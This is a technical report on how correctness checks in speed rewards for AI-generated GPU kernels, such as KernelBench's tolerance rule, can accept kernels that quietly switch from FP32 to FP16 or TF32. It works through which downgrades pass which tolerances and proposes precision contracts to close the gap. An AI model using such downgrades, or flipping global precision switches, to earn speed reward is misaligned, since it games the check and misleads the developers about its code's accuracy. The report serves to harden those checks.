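# Numerical tolerances and precision downgrades in rewards for fast code

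## How a speed reward decides that code is correct

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation, or several fused ones, on a graphics processing unit (GPU). Neural networks run their matrix multiplications, softmaxes and normalisations as kernels, and one kernel can be many times faster than another for the same operation. Language models now write kernels, and developers train these models, or search through their outputs, using a speed reward. This is a score that rises with measured speedup but goes only to code that passes a correctness check. The check runs the new kernel and a trusted implementation, the reference, on a few test inputs and accepts the kernel if the two outputs agree within a numerical tolerance. Some tolerance is unavoidable because computer arithmetic rounds, but the tolerance also allows an easier way to gain speed. A kernel can compute in a less precise number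 format than the task specifies, leave out terms or approximate the result, and still pass the check.

### Why speed makes a convenient reward

Fast kernels are scarce and slow to write. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark whose correctness check much later work adopts, gives the example of attention, the central operation of the Transformer architecture. FlashAttention, an efficient kernel for attention, appeared in 2022, five years after the architecture, and adapting it to NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs took two years from their release. According to the benchmark's launch post, Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, ChatGPT alone uses an estimated half a million kilowatt-hours a day, so even a 5% speedup saves noticeable energy and money.

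Speed also needs no human judge. KernelBench consists of 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a widely used Python library for neural networks, and the model has to replace the PyTorch code with faster code of its own. *ConCuR* (2025), a study of kernel-writing models, scores an answer to such a task as

speedup = (T_Torch / T_kernel) × 1[correct]

where the two T's are running times and 1[correct] equals 1 if the kernel passes the check and 0 if it fails. KernelBench's own summary figure, fast_p, is the fraction of tasks on which the code is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. Under either formula correctness is a gate. Once a kernel is through, it can gain only by running faster, and its accuracy no longer counts for anything.

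These scores are already used for optimization. Ecosyste.ms' *KernelBench* reproduces the project's README, which lists an integration in which a model writes kernels, cloud GPUs evaluate them, and the results become rewards for reinforcement learning. Repeated sampling also selects for high scores. On the tasks that chain several operations, Ouyang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 beat PyTorch with a correct kernel on 4% of tasks with one attempt and on 37% with 100 attempts per task. Extra attempts also increase the chance that a bad kernel happens to pass.

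### Compile, compare, then time

KernelBench's harness first compiles the candidate. It then generates five random inputs of the shape and precision that the task prescribes, runs the reference and the candidate on each, and compares the outputs, which must match for all five. Only the values change between inputs. For example, one task multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix, and the harness tests no other size. Finally, it times the candidate and the reference, taking the mean of 100 runs after three warm-up runs for each.

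Other benchmarks follow the same pattern. Sarkar (2026) writes in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* that KernelBench, TritonBench and GEAK all fix the shape, number format and tolerance for each kernel, while the number of inputs varies. *MetaKernelBench* (2026) still requires a kernel to pass on all five input draws before 10 warm-up calls and 50 timed ones, but it also rechecks the output of three of the timed calls.

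The Scaling Intelligence Lab, the Stanford group behind KernelBench, deliberately used a single shape because kernels tuned to one shape are often much faster than general ones, and it wanted to produce such specialised kernels with little effort. The lab limited each test to five inputs to keep evaluation quick. Ouyang and colleagues supported that number by running 100 generated kernels on 5 inputs and on 100. Fifty kernels passed, 19 returned wrong values, and the other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others. *MultiKernelBench* (2025), which extends the task to other hardware platforms, found the same pattern on two of them.

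The experiment is decent evidence that a sixth draw from the same distribution adds little, but it varied only the number of draws. A kernel whose error is always just within the tolerance would have passed all 100 times and appeared in the table as correct.

### Why two correct kernels disagree

*ConCuR* describes a kernel as correct if its output has the same value as PyTorch's. Taken literally, that test would fail many good kernels because of the way computers store numbers.

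A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a significand with a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only some values, and the gaps between them grow with the size of the number. In the 16-bit format FP16 every whole number up to 2048 is available, but between 2048 and 4096 only the even ones are. Now add 2048, 1 and 1 in FP16:

- From left to right, 2048 + 1 gives 2049, which does not exist in the format. It lies exactly halfway between 2048 and 2050, and the usual rule for ties picks 2048. Adding the second 1 gives 2048 again.
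- Starting with the small numbers, 1 + 1 gives 2, and 2048 + 2 gives 2050, which is exact.

Both programs add the same three numbers without a mistake, but their results differ by 2. The same happens in the 32-bit format FP32 with 16,777,216 in place of 2048.

Real kernels add far more than three numbers. Each output element of the matrix multiplication above is a sum of 131,072 products. Ouyang and colleagues' sample solution adds them one at a time to a running total, whereas a tuned library routine will usually split the sum into blocks, add up the blocks in parallel and combine the partial sums. Much of a kernel's speed comes from how it divides up the work, so a check that required the reference's order of addition would rule out many of the speedups the reward is meant to encourage.

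The reference implementation has no fixed order of arithmetic operations either. According to PyTorch's documentation, operating on a slice of a tensor may not give the same bits as operating on the whole tensor and then taking that slice, and different backends may use different reduction orders or accumulation precision. (A reduction combines many numbers into one, and its accumulation precision is the format of the running total.) In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) lists the choices open to a correct implementation: the order and tree shape of every reduction, its division into tiles, and whether to fuse a multiplication with the following addition, which skips one rounding. Shi concludes that these freedoms make bit-exact testing impossible.

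The number format affects how much two correct results can differ. A format's unit roundoff, u, is the largest relative error from rounding a number in its normal range to the nearest value it can represent.

| Format | Significand bits | Unit roundoff u | Largest value | Smallest normal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| TF32 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
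| FP16 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 65,504 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| BF16 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |

The significand bits here include a leading 1 that the formats do not store. Lists that leave it out, such as the one in *Kernel Validation* from the Zero to AI course notes, show 23 bits for FP32, 10 for FP16 and 7 for BF16. TF32 is NVIDIA's format for fast matrix arithmetic on FP32 data, with the range of FP32 and the precision of FP16. A single rounding to TF32 or FP16 can be 8,192 times as coarse as one to FP32, and a rounding to BF16 can be 65,536 times as coarse. A check on an FP32 task can detect a switch of format only if its tolerance is tight enough to catch errors of that size.

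### The tolerance rule

The usual comparison, which PyTorch offers as the function torch.allclose, has two parameters: an absolute tolerance, atol, and a relative tolerance, rtol. An element of the output passes if

|candidate − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

and the whole output passes only if every element does. The relative term lets the allowance grow with the size of the number, as rounding error tends to. The absolute term sets a floor, so that an element near zero does not have to meet an impossible relative accuracy.

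Suppose an element's reference value is 2.0 and the candidate returns 2.015, an error of 0.015. With atol and rtol both at 10⁻², the allowance is 0.01 + 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.03, so the element passes. With both at 10⁻⁴, the allowance is 0.0003, and the element fails because its error is 50 times too large. Rounding a number near 2.0 to FP32 introduces an error of at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. It would take about 250,000 errors of that size, all in the same direction, to reach the looser allowance and about 2,500 to reach the tighter one.

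For reference values well below atol the floor is nearly the whole allowance, and even an output of zero can pass.

### KernelBench's tolerances over time

KernelBench has changed its two tolerance values over time, so a result on it means little unless the reader knows which values were used. The history below relies on the project's own pages where they cover it.

At launch both tolerances were 10⁻², which the Scaling Intelligence Lab called "a generous threshold enabling precision changes and alternative algorithms". So the designers allowed lower precision on purpose, and a model that moved an FP32 task to FP16 under this version was within the rules. In July 2025, *MultiKernelBench* adopted the same settings from earlier work (five inputs, both tolerances at 10⁻²) and noted that they accommodate BF16 or the still coarser FP8.

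The launch post contradicts another pair of values sometimes given for the early benchmark, atol 10⁻⁵ and rtol 10⁻². Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the post on the revised version, also contradicts them indirectly. It reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, re-evaluated the benchmark and removed 43 tasks, some because their outputs fell within the "10^-2 noise floor". An atol of 10⁻⁵ would not have produced a noise floor that high.

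Version 0.1 also changed the tasks. Dozens of them had run for only microseconds on an H100 GPU, so kernel launch overhead could dominate the measurement. The team enlarged the tensors, aiming for running times between 1 and 15 milliseconds, and repaired tasks whose outputs had collapsed to nearly zero. The running time of the sum reduction rose from 0.0148 to 5.41 milliseconds. The amount of arithmetic and the size of the outputs both affect which errors pass at a given tolerance, so versions 0 and 0.1 are different tests even where their tolerances are the same.

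By March 2026, the code set both atol and rtol to 10⁻⁴ for FP32 and to 10⁻² for FP16 and BF16. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) quotes the same values from the code in September 2026. The exact date of the change is uncertain. It tightened the limit a hundredfold for FP32 tasks, which were the basis for all the results that the project itself had reported by early 2026. A speedup reported "on KernelBench" without a version or a tolerance could have been measured under either limit.

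*KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a hardened version of the benchmark, uses a tolerance of 10⁻³ instead of the new 10⁻⁴. It argues that 10⁻⁴ suits two PyTorch implementations with the same reduction order but is too strict for custom kernels that sum in another valid order. Tightening the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ cut GPT-5.5's correctness on single-operation tasks from 99% to 83% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 98% to 73%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 83%.

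Those percentages alone don't show whether the rejected kernels were legitimate reorderings or precision downgrades, but the kernels' speeds give a hint. Under the stricter limit, the average speedup of accepted kernels rose from 0.90 to 1.25 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.29 to 0.57 for Gemini 3 Flash, which means the limit mostly removed slow kernels. Giving up precision for speed should produce a fast kernel, so the pattern fits the explanation in *KernelBench-Verified* better, at least for these two models.

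PyTorch's comparison function for tests, assert_close, is a useful point of comparison. PyTorch calls its default tolerances strict and encourages users to adapt them. The last column of the table gives the error allowed for an element whose reference value is 2.0.

| Check | Format | atol | rtol | Allowance at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench at launch | FP32 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 0.03 |
| KernelBench, 2026 | FP32 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0003 |
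| KernelBench, 2026 | FP16, BF16 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 0.03 |
| assert_close | FP32 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000126 |
| assert_close | FP16 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 0.00201 |
| assert_close | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 0.03201 |

Measured in each format's unit roundoff, u, the relative tolerances of assert_close are about 22u for FP32, 2u for FP16 and 4u for BF16. KernelBench's FP32 tolerance is now 10⁻⁴, or about 1,700u, down from 10⁻², or about 170,000u, at launch. For BF16, the two checks allow nearly the same error when the expected value is 2.0. assert_close is more lenient for magnitudes above roughly 1.7, while KernelBench is more lenient near zero because its absolute tolerance (atol) is a thousand times larger.

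Shi ran the strict defaults on correct kernels from Liger-Kernel, an open-source library, and they flagged 24% of the runs, often because the low-precision reference was less accurate than the kernel under test. KernelBench's looser check misses many precision faults. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) examines this weakness by injecting faults.

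## Deciding which precision the code may use

Whether a low-precision kernel is faulty depends on the precision its task permits. Passing an FP16 kernel on an FP32 task is correct if the task allows FP16 arithmetic, but it is a false acceptance if the task requires FP32 arithmetic. Anyone building a check therefore has to decide which precision is permitted before choosing a tolerance.

### Optimization or false speedup

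Many engineers tune the number format along with other parameters. In *Accuracy-Aware Mixed-Precision GPU Auto-Tuning*, Heldens and van Werkhoven (2026) search over formats together with block size, tiling strategy and vector width to find the best performance that preserves accuracy. Neural networks usually tolerate lower precision. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), most converge in TF32 as they do in FP32.

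A Stanford group used language models to generate a set of fast kernels. The Decoder's *AI-generated CUDA kernels outperform PyTorch in several GPU-heavy machine learning benchmarks* lists the switch from FP32 to FP16 among the established techniques behind them. According to the summary in 4o4 AI's *Surprisingly fast AI-generated kernels we didn't mean to publish yet*, the group's rules allowed the switch under KernelBench's original tolerance.

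The objection to letting the candidate use FP16 while PyTorch has to stay in FP32 is that part of the speedup comes from the change of format, which a PyTorch user could have made without a new kernel. CloudRift's *Outperforming vLLM and Llama.cpp on Gemma4-12B*, a post promoting a kernel compiler, notes that the Stanford kernels matched or beat PyTorch on several FP32 operations, but that the same run reached only 52% of PyTorch's performance on FP16 matrix multiplication and 9% on FP16 attention. The method looks much stronger against the FP32 baseline than against the FP16 one, though these figures don't show that any of the winning kernels had switched to lower precision, and PyTorch's FP16 routines may simply be better tuned.

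A kernel that uses FP16 is useful to someone who accepts FP16 accuracy, but its speedup should be measured against the fastest baseline that was also allowed to use FP16. The choice of baseline matters even more when speed is the reward, because training puts less pressure on a model to find a better algorithm if it can earn the reward by inserting a cast.

KernelBench leaves the dispute open. In the v0.1 post, Scaling Intelligence Lab lists common reward hacks, such as calling a library routine instead of writing a kernel, and precision downgrades are not among them. The guidance closest to the question is a sanity check against the limits of the hardware:

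- Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion, floating-point operations. An H100 can do about 990 trillion per second in BF16, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds.
- Reading both BF16 inputs and writing the output moves about 96 megabytes, which needs at least 0.029 milliseconds.
- A kernel that finishes in less than the larger of these times, 0.138 milliseconds, cannot have done the work.

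The speed limit depends on the format, and the post works out only the BF16 case. For an FP32 task, the tester would have to use the hardware's FP32 peak. A kernel that beats that limit has either changed format or used an algorithm with fewer multiplications. The sanity check misses a kernel that downgrades precision but still runs slower than the limit.

The version of Ouyang and colleagues' benchmark in Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations, has a "computation precision" setting that defaults to fp32. The setting takes a PyTorch data type, which is the format of a tensor. It doesn't specify what a kernel may do between reading its inputs and writing its output.

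### What a precision contract fixes

A precision contract is a written statement of the formats and rounding steps that an implementation may use. Shi gives the most exact definition, under the name "precision plan". The starting point is a reference program, a sequence of tensor operations in exact real arithmetic. The plan then annotates this program with four kinds of decision:

- the format of every stored intermediate result and every output;
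- the accumulation format of every reduction, including the sums inside a matrix multiplication;
- every quantizer (a step that scales numbers and maps them to a coarse grid), with its format and the group of elements that share a scale;
- the accuracy of every elementary function, such as the exponential.

Informal labels often omit the last two. "4-bit" covers both MXFP4, in which 32 elements share a power-of-two scale, and NVFP4, in which 16 elements share an FP8 scale and the whole tensor has a further FP32 scale. Similarly, "FP32 exponential" can refer to a fast version or a more accurate one. Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, uses a fast version that multiplies x by log₂e and passes the product to an approximate instruction. Rounding that product alone causes a relative error of about u|x|, so Shi allows a relative error of (4 + 2|x|)u for the fast version and 4u for the accurate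 one. At x = −50, these limits are 104u and 4u.

The plan lets an implementation choose the order and tiling of sums and whether to use fused multiply-add. An implementation is correct if it performs the roundings in the plan, in any permitted order, with elementary functions of the stated accuracy. It may skip a rounding only where it fuses a multiplication with an addition. An input can therefore have more than one correct output.

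This freedom does not cover any step that adds a rounding. Suppose a kernel splits a long sum among several groups of threads and combines their partial sums at the end. Keeping the partial sums in FP32 only reorders an FP32 sum, but storing them in BF16 adds roundings, which the plan has to permit. On certain GPUs, PyTorch itself lets FP16 and BF16 matrix multiplications truncate some intermediate sums to the lower precision, and PyTorch lists the BF16 option as on by default. A contract that requires FP32 partial sums for a BF16 task could therefore exclude the PyTorch reference unless the tester turns the option off.

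RMSNorm, which divides each row by its root mean square and multiplies it by learned weights, shows how detailed a plan has to be. In the version from Liger-Kernel that Shi tested with BF16 inputs, the kernel sums the squares in FP32, rounds the normalised row to BF16, applies the weights in FP32 and rounds the result to BF16. Another kernel that people would also call BF16 RMSNorm could keep the normalised row in FP32 until the end and skip the first rounding.

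Writing such plans takes little work. Shi's references for the Liger kernels are 10 to 29 lines each, including the plan. Getting the plans right is harder. One draft treated a BF16 product as FP32, and its check flagged correct kernels as faulty until an audit found the mistake. A plan that is too permissive lets faults go undetected.

### Close to the mathematics, or close to a trusted program

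The contract also needs a target for the output. In what Shi calls accuracy mode, the target is the exact mathematical result, and each rounding in the plan counts as permitted error. In parity mode, the target includes selected rounding steps from a trusted implementation, and the kernel has to reproduce those steps. The kernel can still add numbers in a different order, so its output doesn't have to match bit for bit.

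The two modes can lead to opposite conclusions about the same code. GEGLU is a neural-network operation that multiplies one set of values by a smooth function of another. Hugging Face's widely used implementation rounds an intermediate result to the lower-precision format. Liger-Kernel's version did not until December 2025, when its developers added the rounding step to match. The old kernel was closer to the exact mathematical result, but it had a bug when judged against Hugging Face's implementation.

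Shi ran both versions on 80 inputs, and the accuracy check passed both. A tolerance tuned on ordinary inputs, with PyTorch's output as the reference, failed the old version and passed the new one on 74 inputs. On the other 6, it failed the new version. Shi's parity check could not distinguish the versions. The code may do the operations in any order, so the value just before the rounding step can vary slightly, and a tiny difference there can change the result to the neighbouring BF16 number. The check therefore has to accept either number, and that range also includes the result without the rounding step.

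For a speed reward, accuracy mode is usually the better choice, since parity mode penalises a kernel for keeping more precision than the reference. Parity mode makes sense when a kernel replaces part of an existing model and the model's owners need the new outputs to stay close to the old ones.

### Kernel Contracts

*Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) examines disputes between hardware vendors. Two companies can sell "FP8 attention kernels" that produce different numbers, with no document to show which one is wrong. Veit attributes this to a "claim-scope gap", meaning that agreement depends on decisions that neither the kernel's interface nor its tests record. An FP8 kernel may use either of two FP8 formats, accumulate in FP16 or FP32, return FP8 or BF16, or silently switch to BF16 for awkward shapes. Veit describes four such kernels and estimates that no two agree more closely than about 10⁻².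 A benchmark that compared them with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ would report three of the four as buggy.

A contract in Veit's language has eight parts: an identifier, a scope (the operations it covers), a precondition (on formats, shapes and values), a postcondition (relating output to reference), a tolerance, the reference itself, a measurement protocol, and a violation signature (the pattern of errors that distinguishes a violation of this contract from other failures). The taxonomy built on this language has twelve classes of contract in four families, which cover precision, ordering and determinism, faults introduced by compilers, and exceptional values such as infinities. The first precision class requires a kernel to preserve its declared accumulation format.

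As a worked example, Veit writes separate contracts for FlashAttention-3's numerical accuracy, supported shapes and determinism, because a kernel can satisfy one and violate another. For example, if threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, the result may stay within tolerance but change from run to run.

The numerical contract, however, specifies the input formats and an FP32 reference but no output format, which makes its tolerance hard to interpret. For BF16 inputs, it allows a maximum relative error of 10⁻³ over all elements. If the kernel stores its output in BF16, the final rounding alone can cause a relative error of 3.9 × 10⁻³, so even a kernel with perfect arithmetic would fail.

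Veit's calibration rule is that every contract needs a good implementation, a visibly broken one, and a subtly bad one that passes basic tests. For FlashAttention-3, the subtly bad version computes the softmax in FP16 instead of FP32. If the measurement can't distinguish the subtly bad version from the good one, either the contract or the protocol is too weak. The same method works for a speed reward. The tester writes a kernel that uses the forbidden downgrade and confirms that the check rejects it.

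Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, turned the taxonomy into twelve automated tests, one of which feeds a kernel FP16 inputs and requires it to keep an FP32 running total. They judge each kernel only against the precision it declares. That is fair when auditing kernels that other people wrote, but when the reward is for speed, the task has to specify the precision. Otherwise, the optimizer can get a looser standard by declaring FP16.

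### PyTorch's TF32 switches

A task can specify FP32 tensors and still run in lower precision, because PyTorch may use TF32 for the arithmetic. The hardware then uses only the first 10 stored bits of each input's significand. The number 1 + 2⁻¹² (about 1.000244) becomes 1, so even multiplying a matrix by the identity can change the matrix. The error of about 0.000244 exceeds KernelBench's current FP32 allowance, which is about 0.0002 at that value.

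The defaults have changed. An older copy of PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* lists TF32 as the default for both matrix multiplication and convolution on NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs. *PyTorch and TensorFloat32*, a post on the developers' forum, attributes that choice to speed and to NVIDIA's evidence that many networks still trained successfully, but reports that some programs stopped working as expected. *Precision and Accelerating*, a guide from the medical-imaging library MONAI, says that NVIDIA's PyTorch container sets an environment variable that turns TF32 back on for matrix multiplication.

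| Environment | Matrix multiplication | Convolution |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch before 1.12 | TF32 | TF32 |
| PyTorch 1.12 and later | FP32 | TF32 |
| NVIDIA's container, PyTorch 1.12 and later | TF32 | TF32 |

These settings can give the baseline either lower or higher precision than the candidate. With current defaults, PyTorch runs convolutions in TF32, so a candidate that computes in FP32 is timed against a faster format. The candidate's output will also differ from the reference because of the reference's error. Matrix multiplication baselines run in FP32, or in TF32 if the tester uses NVIDIA's container, so a candidate's measured speedup can change without any change to the code. The switches are also global, so a candidate running in the same process as the reference could turn TF32 on, call PyTorch's own routine and leave the setting changed for whatever runs next.

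MONAI recommends printing the flags when in doubt. This is less simple now that PyTorch is replacing the old `allow_tf32` switches with `fp32_precision` settings that take the values "ieee" or "tf32". In *Influence of `torch.backends.cudnn.fp32_precision`*, a PyTorch forum user reports that the setting prints "none" by default. Setting the value explicitly is safer.

TF32 arithmetic is not the same on all hardware. On AMD's MI300 GPUs, the accumulator rounds down, which gives results a small negative bias. According to PyTorch's documentation, NVIDIA hardware rounds to nearest instead, but Shi measured a bias toward zero in Triton's matrix instruction, `tl.dot`, on two NVIDIA GPUs. A strict contract should therefore specify both the accumulator's format and how it rounds.

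### Correct algorithms that fail the check

Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found that KernelBench v0.1 rejected some matrix multiplication kernels with sound algorithms. One was the textbook kernel, which adds up the products from left to right. They had verified its algorithm in Kuiper, a framework for GPU programs with machine-checked proofs. On a matrix-vector task with sums of 2²⁰ (about a million) products, the kernel's output differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. When they replaced the plain sum with Kahan summation, which tracks and corrects for the rounding error of each addition, the difference fell to about 0.03 and the kernel passed.

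Martínez and Sorensen describe the outputs as of order one, but the allowance would then be about 0.0002, and a difference of 0.03 would also have failed. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the benchmark's softmax task, each output is about 262,000 and the allowance is about 26, which is consistent with both verdicts. The textbook kernel's relative error would then be about 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the contract allows any order of summation, this kernel is correct and was wrongly rejected. A task owner who finds that error unacceptable should add an accuracy requirement to the contract. The Kuiper proof does not help here because it treats floating-point numbers as real numbers and gives no error bound.

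The other failures came from reduced precision. Five generated Triton kernels for matrix multiplication failed at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and passed at 10⁻³. The smallest tolerances that accepted them lay between 7.28 × 10⁻⁴ and 9.15 × 10⁻⁴. Each used `tl.dot`, which by default converts FP32 inputs to TF32 on Ampere and newer GPUs. When Martínez and Sorensen set its `input_precision` option to "ieee", all five passed without any other change, though this option is considerably slower. They regard TF32 and FP32 as equally defensible requirements. That is reasonable when the task doesn't specify a precision, but a speed reward then favors a default setting that the model may not have chosen deliberately. The tolerance of 10⁻³ in *KernelBench-Verified*, meant to admit harmless reorderings, would also admit all five kernels.

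### An example contract

A contract for an FP32 matrix multiplication can be short:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Operation | C = AB, with A of size M × K and B of size K × N |
| Inputs | Finite FP32 values, which the check treats as exact |
| Products | Full FP32 operands; no conversion to TF32, FP16 or BF16 |
| Accumulation | FP32 with rounding to nearest, including all stored partial sums |
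| Output | FP32 |
| Quantizers and elementary functions | None |
| Free choices | Order of summation, tiling, splitting K among threads, fused multiply-add |
| Target | Accuracy mode: the exact product, which the tester approximates in FP64 |
| Baseline | PyTorch with `torch.backends.cuda.matmul.fp32_precision = "ieee"`, set before every run |
| Tolerance | Computed from the rows above and the test inputs |

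Under this contract, the left-to-right kernel is allowed, but the five Triton kernels are not until they use the "ieee" option. Strassen's algorithm, which saves multiplications by first adding parts of the matrices together, is also not allowed because it rounds those extra sums. To permit TF32, the task owner would change the row on products and switch the baseline to "tf32" so that PyTorch gets the same advantage. The FP64 target would stay the same.

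## How a switch to FP16 or TF32 passes a loose tolerance

Running matrix multiplication in TF32 or FP16 instead of FP32 is one of the easiest speedups on a modern GPU, but an FP32 contract forbids it. The lower-precision version runs many times faster, and on common test inputs its extra error can be far smaller than the tolerance. Whether such a kernel passes depends on the tolerance, which step loses precision, and the test inputs.

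### What lower precision gains

A data-center GPU has tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of matrices much faster than its ordinary arithmetic units can. On the H100 they have no full FP32 mode, so a kernel has to give up some precision to use them on FP32 data. NVIDIA lists peak rates for the SXM version of the H100 of 67 trillion operations per second in FP32, 989 trillion in TF32 and 1,979 trillion in FP16. The TF32 and FP16 rates are for sparse multiplication, where half the entries of one matrix are zero in a fixed pattern. The table uses the tensor-core peaks for ordinary matrices, which are half as high. Its last column divides the 137 billion operations of a 4096 × 4096 matrix multiplication by each peak.

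| Format of the products | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Relative to FP32 | Least time for the multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 67 | 1 | 2.05 ms |
| TF32 | 495 | 7.4 | 0.28 ms |
| FP16 | 990 | 14.8 | 0.14 ms |

An FP16 kernel can match a perfect FP32 kernel while running at only about 7% of its own peak throughput. At 20% of its peak, it would finish in 0.69 milliseconds, about three times as fast as the best possible FP32 kernel that performs all the multiplications. An optimizer rewarded for speed can therefore gain more from a cast to FP16 than from a lot of careful work on tiling and scheduling.

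The table also gives the FP32 version of the sanity check that Scaling Intelligence Lab worked out for BF16. A candidate that finishes this FP32 task in 0.69 milliseconds is well below the FP32 lower limit of 2.05 milliseconds, though it would look plausible against the BF16 limit of 0.138 milliseconds.

Storing numbers in 16 bits also halves the memory traffic. The same multiplication moves about 201 megabytes in FP32 and 101 megabytes in FP16, which takes at least 0.060 and 0.030 milliseconds, respectively, at the H100's bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. On an FP32 task, however, the inputs and output must be in FP32, so a kernel for a single operation still moves the full 201 megabytes. A downgrade can reduce traffic only for intermediate results, such as a matrix that one step of a chain writes and the next step reads. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does almost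 no arithmetic and has no intermediate results, so a downgrade barely speeds it up. The incentive to downgrade is strongest for matrix multiplications and for convolutions, which GPUs often compute as matrix multiplications.

Even a program that stores nearly everything in 16 bits may gain little speed. *What Bloats Your Floats?* (2026), a study of precision in scientific computing, found that moving a kernel from FP32 to FP16 halved its main-memory traffic to 483 megabytes but did not speed it up comparably, because memory bandwidth no longer limited the kernel. On one test grid, using an NVIDIA GH200, FP16 ran 1.5 times as fast as FP64, and FP32 ran 1.3 times as fast as FP64.

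### Inputs, running totals and outputs

A matrix multiplication kernel computes each output element as a dot product, multiplying pairs of entries and adding up the products. It can lose precision at several points.

- **Inputs.** The kernel rounds each entry to FP16 or TF32 just before multiplying. The product of two 11-bit significands has at most 22 bits and fits into FP32's 24, so the multiplication itself adds no error. If the running total stays in FP32, the rounding of the inputs is the only loss compared with an ordinary FP32 kernel.
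- **Running total.** The kernel keeps the sum in FP16, so every addition rounds to 11 bits. The rounding gets coarser as the total grows.
- **Output.** The kernel computes the sum accurately, stores it in FP16 and converts it back to FP32, the type that the harness expects. The conversion restores the format but not the lost digits.

FP16 also has a shorter range than TF32, so a total or output well above 65,504 becomes infinite and fails at any tolerance. On uniform inputs, the million-term matrix-vector task would produce sums of about 262,000, which would all overflow.

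### A dot product with 4,096 terms

The figures in this example were calculated for this report. They assume that rounding errors are independent, and "typical error" means the root mean square error. Anyone relying on them should recompute them first, which takes a few lines of NumPy.

Take two vectors of 4,096 entries, all uniform between 0 and 1. The average product is 1/4, so the dot product is close to 1,024. The allowance is then 0.01 + 0.01 × 1,024 = 10.25 with both tolerances at 10⁻², and 0.1025 with both at 10⁻⁴. Now suppose the kernel rounds the inputs to FP16 and does everything else in FP32:

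- Between 0.5 and 1, FP16 numbers are 2⁻¹¹ apart, so rounding moves an entry by at most 2⁻¹², or 0.00024. Smaller entries move less. Over the whole interval, the typical error of an entry is about 0.00011.
- The error of a product xy is roughly y times the error of x plus x times the error of y. Its typical size is about 0.000087.
- The 4,096 errors have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of their number. It comes to 64 × 0.000087, or about 0.006.

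The error is about 1,800 times smaller than the looser allowance and 18 times smaller than the tighter one, so the downgrade passes both easily. (The guaranteed bound, with every error at its largest and in the same direction, is about 1.)

The downgrade is even harder to detect in longer sums, because the error grows with the square root of the number of terms, while the result and the allowance grow in proportion to the number of terms. One of KernelBench's matrix multiplications has 131,072-term sums. With uniform inputs, the results would be near 32,768 and the error about 0.03. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the allowance would be about 3.3, roughly a hundred times the error.

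TF32 has the same 11 significand bits as FP16, so rounding the inputs to TF32 gives nearly the same error, 0.006. FP16 differs only below 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, where it loses further precision, and hardly any entries are that small.

This holds only if the kernel rounds to the nearest TF32 number. A kernel can also drop the 13 lowest bits of each FP32 number, which rounds it toward zero. With positive inputs, the errors then all have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling. The result is about 0.67 too low, which passes at 10⁻² but fails at 10⁻⁴. The relative error is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ regardless of the length of the sum.

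That figure may explain why the five Triton kernels that Martínez and Sorensen tested needed tolerances between 7.28 × 10⁻⁴ and 9.15 × 10⁻⁴. If their inputs were also uniform between 0 and 1, rounding to nearest would have produced errors far below 10⁻⁴. Dropped bits, together with the bias toward zero that Shi measured in `tl.dot`, would have produced errors in about the range of those tolerances.

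### When the running total is in FP16

With the same uniform inputs, a kernel that adds the products one at a time to an FP16 total fails by a wide margin. Once the total passes 512, FP16 values are 0.5 apart, so adding a product below 0.25 leaves the total unchanged. About 60% of the products are that small. Products between 0.25 and 0.75 add 0.5, and larger ones add 1. On average, each product adds 0.219 instead of 0.25. Earlier losses are smaller, at about 4% per product when the total is between 256 and 512 and almost nothing at the start.

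The total ends near 950 instead of 1,024. The shortfall of about 74, or 7%, is seven times the allowance at 10⁻² and more than 700 times the allowance at 10⁻⁴. If the sum continued, the total would stop growing at 2,048 after about 11,000 terms, because adding 1 or less to 2,048 has no effect in FP16. A sum of 131,072 terms would therefore return 2,048 instead of roughly 32,768.

The same downgrade can pass if the kernel adds the products in a different order. If it adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, it always adds numbers of similar size. Small products are no longer lost to rounding when added to a large total, and the typical error falls to about 0.35. That is still too large for most elements at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but it passes easily at 10⁻². A kernel that splits a sum among many threads adds in roughly this way, so a fast parallel kernel with an FP16 total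 can pass the looser check even though a simple loop fails it.

### Inputs with mean zero

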